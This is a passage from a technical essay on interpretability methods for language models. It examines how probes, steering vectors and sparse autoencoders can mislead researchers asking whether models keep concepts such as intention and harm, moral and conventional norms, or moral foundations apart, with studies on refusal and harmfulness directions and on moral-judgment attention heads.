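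Finally, the researcher repeats the measurements, using one set of texts to choose the components and another to test them. Among thousands of neurons, some will match any concept by chance on a given set of texts. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how many standard deviations separate a neuron's responses to its preferred concept from its other responses. In a representative model, the most selective neurons scored about 6 on the texts used to choose them and about 2 on new texts.

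Removing part of a model usually damages several abilities, so a removal experiment also needs a comparison. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) therefore counts a removal as specific only if it harms the matching function more than the other functions. Only one of its 300 pairwise tests passed. For the same reason, Liga and colleagues compared moral questions with questions about other standards.

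### Why a good probe is weak evidence

In text where intention and harm agree 95% of the time, a probe that detects only harm will classify intention correctly 95% of the time. So a probe can score highly on ordinary text even if the model has no concept of intention. Even in a set where intention and harm are balanced against each other, a probe may learn to detect words such as "deliberately", so the test scenes should express intention in ways that the training scenes did not.

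Whether a probe transfers to new material is often a matter of degree. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, then tested them on unseen kinds of error. The probes usually succeeded, so the models seem to have some general signal of grammaticality. But probes trained and tested on the same kind of error were more accurate, by an average of 14% at the point of the error and 6.6% at the end of the sentence. An intention probe that works on building-site examples but somewhat less well on kitchen examples would likewise suggest a common signal plus something specific to the setting.

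A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for the intermediate values that models compute while answering arithmetic questions. With up to 5,249 questions, the best standard probe on a Qwen model scored 0.19, while a method based on minimal pairs scored 0.91. With 45,249 questions, the probe still scored only 0.52. Much of the variation in a hidden state is unrelated to the property under test, and subtracting the hidden states of a minimal pair cancels it out. Researchers should therefore examine these differences before concluding that a model has no concept of intention.

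### Small angles and right angles

Suppose a researcher computes a direction for intention and another for harm, each as the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts, and finds that the directions nearly coincide. It is tempting to infer a single concept. But suppose the model keeps the two properties on perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length one. Let each property occur in half the texts, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The texts with intention then also contain more harm, and the texts with harm more intention, so the computed directions are proportional to

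$$v_1 + \rho v_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \rho v_1 + v_2, \qquad\text{with}\qquad \cos\theta = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2}.$$

Although the model's own directions are at right angles, a correlation of only 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.99. In a balanced two-by-two set, the correlation $\rho$ and the cosine are both zero.

Perpendicular directions don't establish that there are two concepts either. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare three tests of whether two autoencoder features are the same, based on their directions, the texts that activate them and their effects on the output. They prove that the first two tests can disagree completely, because features can have the same direction and never be active on the same text, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together.

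Different directions in the hidden state can also have the same effect on the output. If later layers turn a small change $d$ in the hidden state into a change $Jd$ in the output, where $J$ is a matrix, then $Jd_1$ can equal $Jd_2$ even when $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular. For example, a model could store intention and harm in separate dimensions while every later layer used only their sum. A probe would separate the roofers perfectly, but the model would treat them alike.

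### What one successful steering vector leaves open

A direction that changes the output in the expected way is better evidence than an angle, but the best direction for reading a property is usually not the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this in three models with a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

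Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, $\Sigma_W$ describes how hidden states vary within each group, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a number the researcher sets. When $\lambda$ is large, $w_\lambda$ is close to the plain difference. When $\lambda$ is small, $w_\lambda$ gives less weight to dimensions along which members of the same group vary a lot.

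Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at strengths where each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In the example above, however, intention and harm are correlated, so the plain difference for intention includes $\rho v_2$, a component of harm. A probe with a small $\lambda$ discounts that component because harm varies within both groups. A researcher who steers with the plain difference may therefore change the harm reading as well, and wrongly conclude that the model merges intention and harm.

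The size of a steering effect also depends on choices unrelated to the concept. When Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models at a fixed layer, without scaling the steering vector to the hidden state, larger models appeared easier to steer. But adding the vector changed the hidden state by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. When they scaled the vector to the hidden state and used other concepts to choose the layer and strength, they found no significant trend with model size, although they could not rule out a moderate one. They also found that the effect peaks at a low or moderate strength and then declines, as stronger steering degrades the text.

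Their controls would suit a test of merging. The direction for a concept must favour that concept over an alternative, the direction for the alternative must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. When the layer and strength were chosen on separate concepts, between 71% and 100% of concepts passed in the five models. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced basic feature steering in Llama 3.1 but found it sensitive to layer, strength and context. They also had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart, and most suspected mergers involve concepts with similar themes.

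### A harmfulness direction that tracked refusal

The confusion of harmfulness with refusal is a real example of how a contrast set can mislead. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and researchers had found a direction that controls whether a model refuses. They often assumed that this direction also represented how harmful the request was. A contrast set of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted cannot test this assumption, because harmfulness and refusal always change together in that set.

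In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmless requests that a model refused and harmful ones that it accepted. They tested whether the hidden states for each kind of mistake resembled those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the hidden states grouped by harmfulness, whatever the model went on to do. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model refused. The token position a researcher chooses therefore affects whether the direction tracks harmfulness or refusal.

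Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine of only about 0.1. Yet adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse it, so counting refusals could not show which property a direction represented. They therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

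The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence than the switch to "Certainly", because pushing the model towards refusing might also produce "No". In the example of a harmful request, the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly", which was correct, to "No". The direction therefore seems to favour negative replies regardless of the correct answer, so the unchanged "No" doesn't show that the model's judgment of harm stayed the same. Still, the two directions push the answer to the same question in opposite ways, which is hard to explain if they represent a single concept. The four groups also weren't minimal pairs. For instance, the harmful requests that a model accepts by mistake may be subtler than those it refuses.

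### Four known concepts

Researchers rarely know in advance which concepts a model separates, so they cannot tell whether a method has given the right answer. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, addressed this by testing the methods on simple properties of sentences. They used an artificial grammar to generate 382,884 English sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, with positive sentiment and a science domain.

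Mueller and colleagues could set the correlation between two properties of the sentences, for example by making most sentences about science positive. They changed only the data used to train the interpretability tools, not the language models (Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B), so any confusion between the properties that grew with the correlation came from the tools. They compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including two designed for other geometries or paired examples, as well as probes and individual neurons.

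Probes identified the properties far better than the other methods did. In theory, a method can separate two properties given only a couple of examples in which they differ. In practice, most methods, including probes, got worse once the correlation between properties exceeded 0.5. The sparse shift autoencoder maintained its performance until the correlation reached 1.

At this stage, most of the autoencoders' features responded to only one of the four properties, although each property was spread over many features, and probes kept improving until they could use at least ten features. By the usual standards, features this selective should let a researcher change a sentence's tense without affecting its sentiment.

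Mueller and colleagues tested this by raising one feature at a time to five times its normal maximum and using probes on the final layer to see which properties changed. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in the log probability of property $j$ when they steer towards property $i$, the selectivity of the feature is

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_j|},$$

where the sum leaves out other values of the same property, such as negative sentiment when the target is positive sentiment. Steering did increase the target property. But average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve conditions and 0.62 in the other, so in most conditions the side effects together were roughly three or four times as large as the intended effect. A few features did much better, with a best score of 2.74.

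The features still didn't interact. When the researchers steered two at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose a tense feature adds 2 to the score for past tense and 1 to the score for negative sentiment, and a sentiment feature adds 3 to the score for negative sentiment. Together they add 4 to negative sentiment, which is exactly the sum, even though the tense feature affects sentiment. Features that operate in separate spaces can therefore still affect the same properties of the output. The version that Mueller and colleagues published at ACL in July 2026 reaches the same conclusion.

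The models clearly distinguish tense from sentiment, since a probe for either one performed at chance on the other. Yet steering one often affected the other. So if steering a model towards intention also changes its answer about harm, that alone is not evidence that it has merged the two concepts. To count as evidence, the effect on harm has to be clearly larger than the effect on an unrelated property, such as whether the scene is in the past tense.

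The models are small, the sentences are much simpler than ordinary text, and raising a feature to five times its maximum may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. A smaller increase might have fewer side effects. But the test was otherwise favourable to the tools, because they had only four well-defined properties to separate.

### How dictionary size changes the number of concepts

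The number of features that a sparse autoencoder finds depends on the size of its dictionary, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, so listing those features is not a reliable way to count concepts. They give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one. Because training rewards the use of few features at a time, it favours the nine combinations when the dictionary has room for them.

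The same could happen with the building-site scenes. A small dictionary might have one feature for trouble on a ladder, a larger one might have two, for intention and injury, and a still larger one might have three, for attacks, accidents and failed attempts. The number of concepts a researcher counted in the same model would then depend on the size of the dictionary.

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and inserted features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. For instance, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated existing ones. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on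 the features of a large one, and found that many could be broken into more general parts. A feature for Albert Einstein became a combination of science, fame, Germany and a few other elements. These parts explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions, so the decomposition is incomplete.

Feature splitting, as with the two kinds of "bank", can make one concept look like several, especially when the concept is continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an autoencoder may cover such a concept with many features that each respond to a small part of its range. A model's estimate of how badly someone is hurt might then appear as separate features for bruises, fractures and deaths.

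A general concept can seem to have gaps because of absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, the feature for words that start with S may miss "short". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for one general and one specific feature, more absorption lowers the penalty on active features while the reconstruction remains perfect, so training encourages it. If a feature for poisoning absorbed part of a feature for deliberate harm, a researcher who looked only at the general feature might conclude that the model doesn't represent poisoning as deliberate.

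Researchers detect absorption by comparing the autoencoder with a probe. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the standard test, which uses the first letter of words. Researchers use a probe to find the direction for a letter, then find the features that best identify that letter and count the words on which those features fail. They record a split if adding another feature clearly improves detection.

Hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small mixes correlated properties, has the opposite effect. *Feature Hedging* measured this in real language models by adding 64 features to trained autoencoders and checking whether the old features changed in the directions of the new ones. Hedging was much stronger in small dictionaries but persisted even with 65,536 features. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so enlarging the dictionary to avoid false mergers tends to produce more false gaps.

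The number of features that an autoencoder may use at once also affects whether it mixes concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this in a toy model where an average of 11 features were active at once. Autoencoders that used 11 recovered the features exactly. Those that used only 5 mixed correlated features, and every feature they learned was affected. Those that used 18 still learned many features correctly. The right number for a language model is unknown, so a suspected merger should still appear when researchers change this setting, as well as when they change the dictionary size.

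Even the random numbers that start a sparse autoencoder's training affect which features it learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared between runs that differed only in these numbers. The differences may matter less than this suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, features that rarely reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, these features also occupied much the same region of the hidden-state space in every run. A researcher can therefore trust a recurring group of features more than any single feature in it.

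Minimal pairs can't show whether a model has one concept or two if the researcher only counts how many features change. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that how much the meaning changed for people did not match how much the set of active features changed. Two scenes may activate nearly the same features and still differ in the respect that matters for blame.

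### Labels from the strongest examples

Most automatic labelling methods give each feature a single description, which can hide a second meaning. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) instead collect 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate a feature, sort them into five clusters and have a language model describe each cluster. Earlier work had suggested that one neuron in GPT-2 XL might have a single meaning, but PRISM gave it separate descriptions for quantities and for indefinite articles.

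Kopf and colleagues tested descriptions of features by generating new texts to match each description and checking whether the feature was more active on those than on random texts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored an average of 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, against 0.64 for a method that gives one description. The average over all five was 0.65, so much of the advantage came from choosing the best one. PRISM showed no clear gain for sparse autoencoder features. Its best description scored 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in a Gemma model, against 0.57 and 0.58 for the other method.

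Giving a neuron several labels would help if it responds to unrelated things, but would help less if it merges two concepts. PRISM takes its excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations. If a feature adds intention and harm, attacks score 2 and will fill most of that top 1%, while accidents and failed attempts score 1 and may not appear. The five descriptions might then describe five kinds of attack, and a reader could reasonably call the feature "intent to harm". PRISM also fixes the number of clusters in advance, so that number can't be used to count concepts. A label is safer if the researcher has checked the feature on all four versions of the scenes.

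### From results to a verdict

If a model separates two concepts in even one context, it hasn't merged them, so a researcher needs to see it fail to separate them in several contexts before concluding that it merges them. The table applies when people have validated the scenes and the researcher has chosen layers, directions and components on separate data.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
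| A probe distinguishes failed attempts from accidents in unfamiliar scenes, and steering along it changes "meant it" much more than "was hurt" | Two concepts |
| The same, but an injury raises the intention reading when the scene leaves the motive open | Two concepts that go together |
| Probes distinguish attacks from accidents, but old and new probes fail on failed attempts against accidents, and steering changes both answers far more than it changes an unrelated property | Probably a merged concept, if other layers and contexts give the same result |
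| Neither probes nor differences within minimal pairs reveal intention, and the model's answers follow harm alone | Intention is probably absent |
| Removing the same components lowers blame for failed attempts and accidents, but the model still knows who meant it | Two concepts with a shared mechanism |
| One feature responds to both failed attempts and accidents, other features distinguish them, and the model uses both kinds | Two concepts under a broader category |
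| One autoencoder feature responds to both, but a probe or another dictionary separates them | The tool may have merged them, and the model's use of the difference still needs testing |
| A probe distinguishes them, but steering and removal have no effect on the model's answers | Undecided, because the model may not use the difference |

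## Do models judge moral wrongs differently from bad manners or bad planning?

People disapprove of mocking a crying child, avoiding the host at a party and forgetting the tent on a camping trip, but most would call only the first immoral. Psychologists disagree about what explains this difference. Turiel (1983) treats moral judgment as a domain of its own, partly because people think that no authority can permit a moral wrong. For example, they think a school can make it acceptable to call teachers by their first names, but not to hit a classmate.

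Haidt (2001) and Sripada and Stich (2007) see moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity. They can accept that people tell cruelty from rudeness, but they doubt that people judge cruelty with a capacity that serves morality alone. This question is easier to investigate in a language model than in a person, because researchers can copy or remove parts of the model and measure how much each judgment changes.

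### Pairs that differ in one standard

When a model completes a sentence about whether stealing medicine for a dying child is morally right, a component that changes its answer might be responding to the moral subject, to the request to judge what someone did, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues separated these possibilities with minimal pairs of short phrases that differ by one standard.

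| Standard | Better version | Worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming the hedges | Hacking the hedges | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic | 24 |
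| None (descriptive) | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 candidate pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with them about which version was better and whether the standard was moral, non-moral or absent. On a scale from 0 to 3, the moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the pairs for the other four norms, so people do see the intended contrast. But the researchers did not ask them whether an authority could permit the act, so the categories follow ordinary usage rather than Turiel's criteria.

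The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase came after two fixed sentences, in which a sunny day was good and a flat tire was bad. The phrase ended in either "is morally" or "is". A model's score for a phrase was the total probability it gave to 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total it gave to 14 disapproving ones. The score for the better version of a phrase minus the score for the worse version measured how strongly the model preferred the better one.

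To find out which attention heads produce this preference, Liga and colleagues ran the worse version with one head's output copied from the better version. If $e_{ih}$ is the resulting change in the score on pair $i$ for head $h$, the head's share of the effect is

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|},$$

where the sum includes every head in the model.

### How a general component can look moral

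In the smallest Llama model, before this division, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on an earlier set of descriptive controls. This is probably because the model's overall verdict changed more on moral pairs, which increased nearly every head's effect, and not because most heads specialise in moral judgement. Suppose a head changes the score by 0.10 on a moral pair where the effects of all heads add up to 0.40, and by 0.05 on an etiquette pair where they add up to 0.20. Its raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total is 25% on both.

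The earlier controls also had different endings, such as "is typically", and different answer words. Average raw effects in that model were 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on these controls. The ratio fell to 1.03 when the researchers compared moral pairs with non-moral norms that had the same ending and answer words. Moral content therefore hadn't caused the difference, but the comparison doesn't show whether the ending, the answer words or the descriptive content had.

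A third error is to choose and test components on the same items. Any two sets of phrases spread their effects across the heads slightly differently, so heads chosen for their large share of the effect on moral pairs will tend to favour those pairs even if they don't respond to moral content. Liga and colleagues tested their heads on new pairs, and also chose heads on the other norms for comparison. With "morally" in the prompt, ten heads chosen on half of the moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the remaining moral pairs as on the other norms. Ten heads chosen on the other norms favoured those norms by a factor of 1.01. Without the word, the heads chosen on the other norms were more selective (1.12, against 0.99 for those chosen on moral pairs).

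### The same heads for every norm

The main test used the ten attention heads in each model that had seemed most tied to morality in the original search. If these heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 across the 14 models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs. Even then, they had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they were not just responding to the word "morally".

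These heads also mattered about equally for every norm. With the word present, replacing their output with its average reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms. Without the word, the reductions were 18% and 21%. The researchers also tested the heads outside the minimal pairs, on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgment. Removing the heads shrank the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. This is good evidence that the heads have a role in moral verdicts, but the scenarios have no non-moral counterpart, so they can't show whether that role is specific to morality.

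Even "normative" may be too narrow a name for the heads. They accounted for a larger share of the effect on norms than on the original descriptive pairs, which were all about things. But the gap shrank when the researchers added descriptive pairs about people, such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair". These pairs don't involve judging anyone's conduct, yet when the word "morally" was left out, the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on them as on the norms. The models seem to use the heads for whatever is good or bad for a person, which is a wider capacity than the one Haidt, Sripada and Stich describe.

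Steering gave a similar result. Liga and colleagues computed a direction from pairs of better and worse versions of moral and other normative phrases, then added it to the hidden state three quarters of the way through each model. This made the verdicts on moral, other normative and descriptive phrases more favourable in all 14 models.

The heads don't account for all judgments, however. In one test, the models chose between the two versions as "Option A" and "Option B", with no evaluative word in the prompt or the answer. Removing the heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets of ten in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other norms. The instruction-tuned models also completed raw phrases without their usual chat format. The findings therefore apply best to verdicts a model expresses in words such as "good" or "wrong", and less clearly to the advice it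 would give in a conversation.

### Features that detect a word

Sparse autoencoders could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. In each of 14 dictionaries, Liga and colleagues found between 37 and 222 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Someone who read only the passages that activate these features might label them "moral judgment".

Changing the last word of the prompt showed that this label would be wrong. In one dictionary, the features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When the neutral prompts ended in "morally", the activation rose to 0.096, and when the moral prompts ended in "typically", it fell to 0.007. On the new pairs, when a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", the features in the 14 dictionaries reached 70 to 99% of their activation on moral phrases. "Ethically" produced about four fifths of the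 usual activation and "socially" about half. Starting the prompt with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect, because the features respond mainly to the word at the position where researchers measure their activation.

This doesn't show that the models lack features for moral content. The dictionaries reproduced whole hidden states fairly well but missed most of the change between the two versions of a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 reconstructed that change less accurately than if they had predicted no change. A smaller group of features, chosen to separate moral pairs from pairs about other norms, did respond more strongly to moral content in 11 dictionaries.

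### The models still know which standard applies

To test whether the models distinguish the standards, Liga and colleagues ended each phrase with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". Given five example sentences, the models agreed with the annotators 81 to 92% of the time, as mentioned earlier. Without the examples, agreement was 54 to 76%, where guessing would give 20%. The examples taught the models the format and the labels but contained none of the test phrases, so the models must already have been able to make most of the distinction.

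The hidden states distinguish moral phrases from phrases about other norms even when the prompt doesn't ask for the distinction. The researchers tested this in the eight models with up to three billion parameters, using prompts that ended in just "is". They applied a Jacobian lens, which estimates which next words a hidden state favours by replacing the remaining layers with their average linear effect. When they compared a random moral phrase with a random phrase about another norm, the lens at the best layer gave the moral words a higher probability for the moral phrase 95 to 99% of the time.

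The lens also gives a direction for the moral words, which can be changed to test whether the models use the information. Removing this direction, reversing it or replacing it with the direction for another standard reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 8% in most of these models, and by up to 19% in one. The preference on pairs for the other norms fell by about half as much or not at all. The effect was specific to moral pairs in seven of the eight models. The effect is small, but the test changed only one direction at one layer, and the models may hold the same information elsewhere.

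Adding a direction for moral content had a less specific effect. This direction was the average difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms. Adding it made the models more likely to call any phrase a matter of morality, but it also made their verdicts on every kind of phrase less favourable when the prompt asked for one. Text about morality is often about wrongdoing, so the direction probably contains a general negative tone as well as the moral standard. A researcher who added it and saw harsher judgments might wrongly conclude that the model had started to reason morally.

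The moral phrases also differ from the others in topic, which could explain why the models can sort them. Liga and colleagues addressed this with matched pairs that describe the same situation but change who bears the risk. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, whereas driving off without fastening your own is mainly imprudent. The models gave more probability to moral words for the version with the child in a median of 84% of 35 such cases. A classifier trained only on the main pairs picked out the moral version in about 90% of cases. Language models checked these items instead of people, after the researchers confirmed that the models' ratings agreed well with those of the human annotators.

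In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models judged harm to others more severely than the same harm to oneself. No combination showed the reverse. None of the components the researchers had found explains much of this difference. For example, a few hundred neurons in four Llama models had seemed specific to morality, because removing them weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9% and barely changed other verdicts. But in the two of these models where the comparison was clearest, removing the neurons weakened the verdicts on a child's seatbelt and on one's own by nearly the same amount. These neurons seem to respond to the kind of situation that moral phrases describe rather than to the moral standard.

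### A shared mechanism, or one broad idea of badness?

These models have not merged the immoral with the rude or the unwise, because they reliably treat them differently in the context "is a matter of". They also have a concept of a moral standard. The evidence best fits a shared mechanism, in which the same heads produce the verdict for every norm, while the hidden state also contains information about which norm applies. A classifier could identify the standard from the output of the ten verdict heads 83% of the time, but it did equally well with ten random heads. Information about the standard is therefore spread through the model rather than concentrated in the verdict heads.

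A broader category of "bad", with the immoral and the rude as two kinds, is harder to rule out. In the case of the roofers, the broader category was "safety incident", which is not itself a verdict, so an experiment could distinguish it from a mechanism that assigns blame. Here the category would itself be a verdict, so removing the heads should weaken the verdict and leave the standard intact whether the heads form a mechanism that several concepts share or represent one concept that covers them all. The choice between these descriptions may not matter much for predicting the model's behaviour.

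Either way, it would be misleading to say that the model condemned an act because it was immoral. The model would have used the same attention heads to condemn a merely careless act, and the information that the matter is moral seems to add only a little.

The experiments also don't show whether the models draw Turiel's distinction, in which moral wrongs, unlike bad manners, stay wrong even if an authority permits them. A model could learn which acts people call immoral and which they call bad manners without drawing that distinction. One could test this by adding a sentence in which a host says that guests needn't greet him, or a teacher says that pupils may mock a crying child. If the model draws Turiel's distinction, the host's permission should remove most of its disapproval, and the teacher's should remove little.

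### Is there one kind of moral wrong or several?

Psychologists also disagree about whether moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns or mostly on one. Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop, lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. It calls care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" because they hold groups together. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray (2018) argue instead that moral judgments mostly reduce to perceived harm between people. On their view, someone who condemns flag burning sees a victim, perhaps the families of dead soldiers.

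*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) places the human evidence somewhere between the two. Surveys often find several dimensions, but these are correlated, and brain imaging shows patterns of activity that overlap but remain distinguishable.

Surveys of language models can't settle whether the models keep these concerns separate. Kirgis (2025) found in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* that models rely on different moral foundations from a nationally representative human sample, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. But a model can give loyalty unusual weight without confusing it with authority.

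Yu and colleagues therefore examined the hidden states of 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used just over 200 short scenes for each of the five foundations and for breaches of social norms. For each foundation, they subtracted the average hidden state for the social norms from the average for that foundation, then used the resulting direction to score Reddit posts that people had labelled. They measured the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, in units of the spread within the groups.

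In the seven models without instruction tuning, all five foundations differed modestly from the baseline posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 units. In the median model, a random post about authority, the clearest foundation, scored higher than a random baseline post about 61% of the time, compared with only 56% for loyalty. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the layer with the largest separation on the same posts. They call the baseline posts "social norms" but also describe them as non-moral, so the result is weaker evidence about manners than the label suggests.

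The distances between foundations are more relevant to merging. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in every model, at 0.06 to 0.27 units apart. In the instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters, they were 0.07 units apart, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. This looks more like three groups (care, sanctity and the other three foundations) than five separate foundations or the two groups that the theory predicts. It also qualifies the study's main-text conclusion that models separate morality into several irreducible dimensions.

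Steering showed that the directions affect the models' answers. Adding a foundation's direction made the models agree more with questionnaire items about that foundation, and the response was nearly linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. But a direction that increased agreement with every moral statement would also pass this test, because the test only measures each direction's effect on its own foundation. A direction from authority towards care was more informative, because it should raise some values and lower others. In 76% of cases, it changed values on a separate questionnaire as the theory predicts, such as by raising benevolence and lowering conformity. It shifted political self-description as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

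### What the foundations have in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined how much the moral foundations have in common. For each of six foundations, including liberty, the study trained and tested a probe on three OLMo models, using 40 pairs of a moral sentence and a similar neutral one. The cosines between the six probe directions should be close to 1 if the models had only a general detector of moral content, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common.

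In the smallest model, the average cosine was 0.26. When $k$ directions all have the same cosine $c$ with one another, their largest common component accounts for a fraction

$$\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}$$

of their total squared length. For six directions with a cosine of 0.26, this is 38%. It would be 100% if they coincided and 17% if they were all perpendicular. So the foundations share a substantial component, but most of each direction is its own.

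The shared component could have come from the contrast between moral and neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson checked this with six non-moral properties, such as tense and sentiment, each with its own matched neutral sentences. The average cosine between the properties was only 0.013. It rose to 0.53 when they all shared one set of neutral sentences, so a shared contrast set can easily create an apparent common concept.

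This control also weakens the study's own replication. The replication used 30 scenes from an established set and compared all six foundations with one neutral baseline, so its average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62 may largely reflect that shared baseline. The original result avoids this problem, but moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and the study did not test emotional sentences without moral content. The common component may therefore be emotional charge rather than morality.

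How the directions changed during training is consistent with models learning broad distinctions before fine ones. The average cosine between directions rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. A common moral or emotional component seems to have formed early, after which the directions for the different foundations gradually became less similar.

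Dilemmas provide some evidence that the models distinguish the foundations within a single text. If they do, a probe for dilemmas between care and authority, for instance, should overlap more with the directions for care and authority than with those for loyalty and sanctity. Across 15 kinds of dilemma, the two relevant foundations accounted for about 12% of the dilemma direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Most of the direction is unexplained, and some of it probably reflects the narrative style of the dilemmas.

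Neither study found the individualizing and binding groups, although Reblitz-Richardson's test had little chance of detecting them. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible $p$-value was 0.10. Sanctity was usually far from the other foundations in the first study, but in the second it fell in the same cluster as care at 10 of 16 layers. The clusters in the second study are weak, however. At the layer reported in most detail, all the cosines were between 0.19 and 0.33, and the cosine between care and sanctity was slightly below average.

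Yu and colleagues see the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several foundations. But Schein and Gray claim that perceived harm drives the condemnation of both disloyalty and disobedience, which is compatible with people recognising the two as different. The models in Liga and colleagues' study show how this could work, since they can identify which standard applies but reach every verdict through the same heads. A better test would vary how harmful a disloyal act seems, while keeping the disloyalty the same, and measure whether the verdict changes with the perceived harm.

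Of these moral concerns, loyalty and authority are the most likely to be merged. They were close together in all 14 models Yu and colleagues studied, and they had the highest cosine similarity at the layer just mentioned. But neither study compared texts in which loyalty and authority conflict. Suppose one clerk obeys her manager's order to report a teammate, putting authority above loyalty, while another defies the order to protect the teammate. If probes could not tell such cases apart, and steering towards loyalty changed the model's answers about authority as much as its answers about loyalty, this would be strong evidence that the model had one concept for both.

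## Do models separate what someone intended from what happened?

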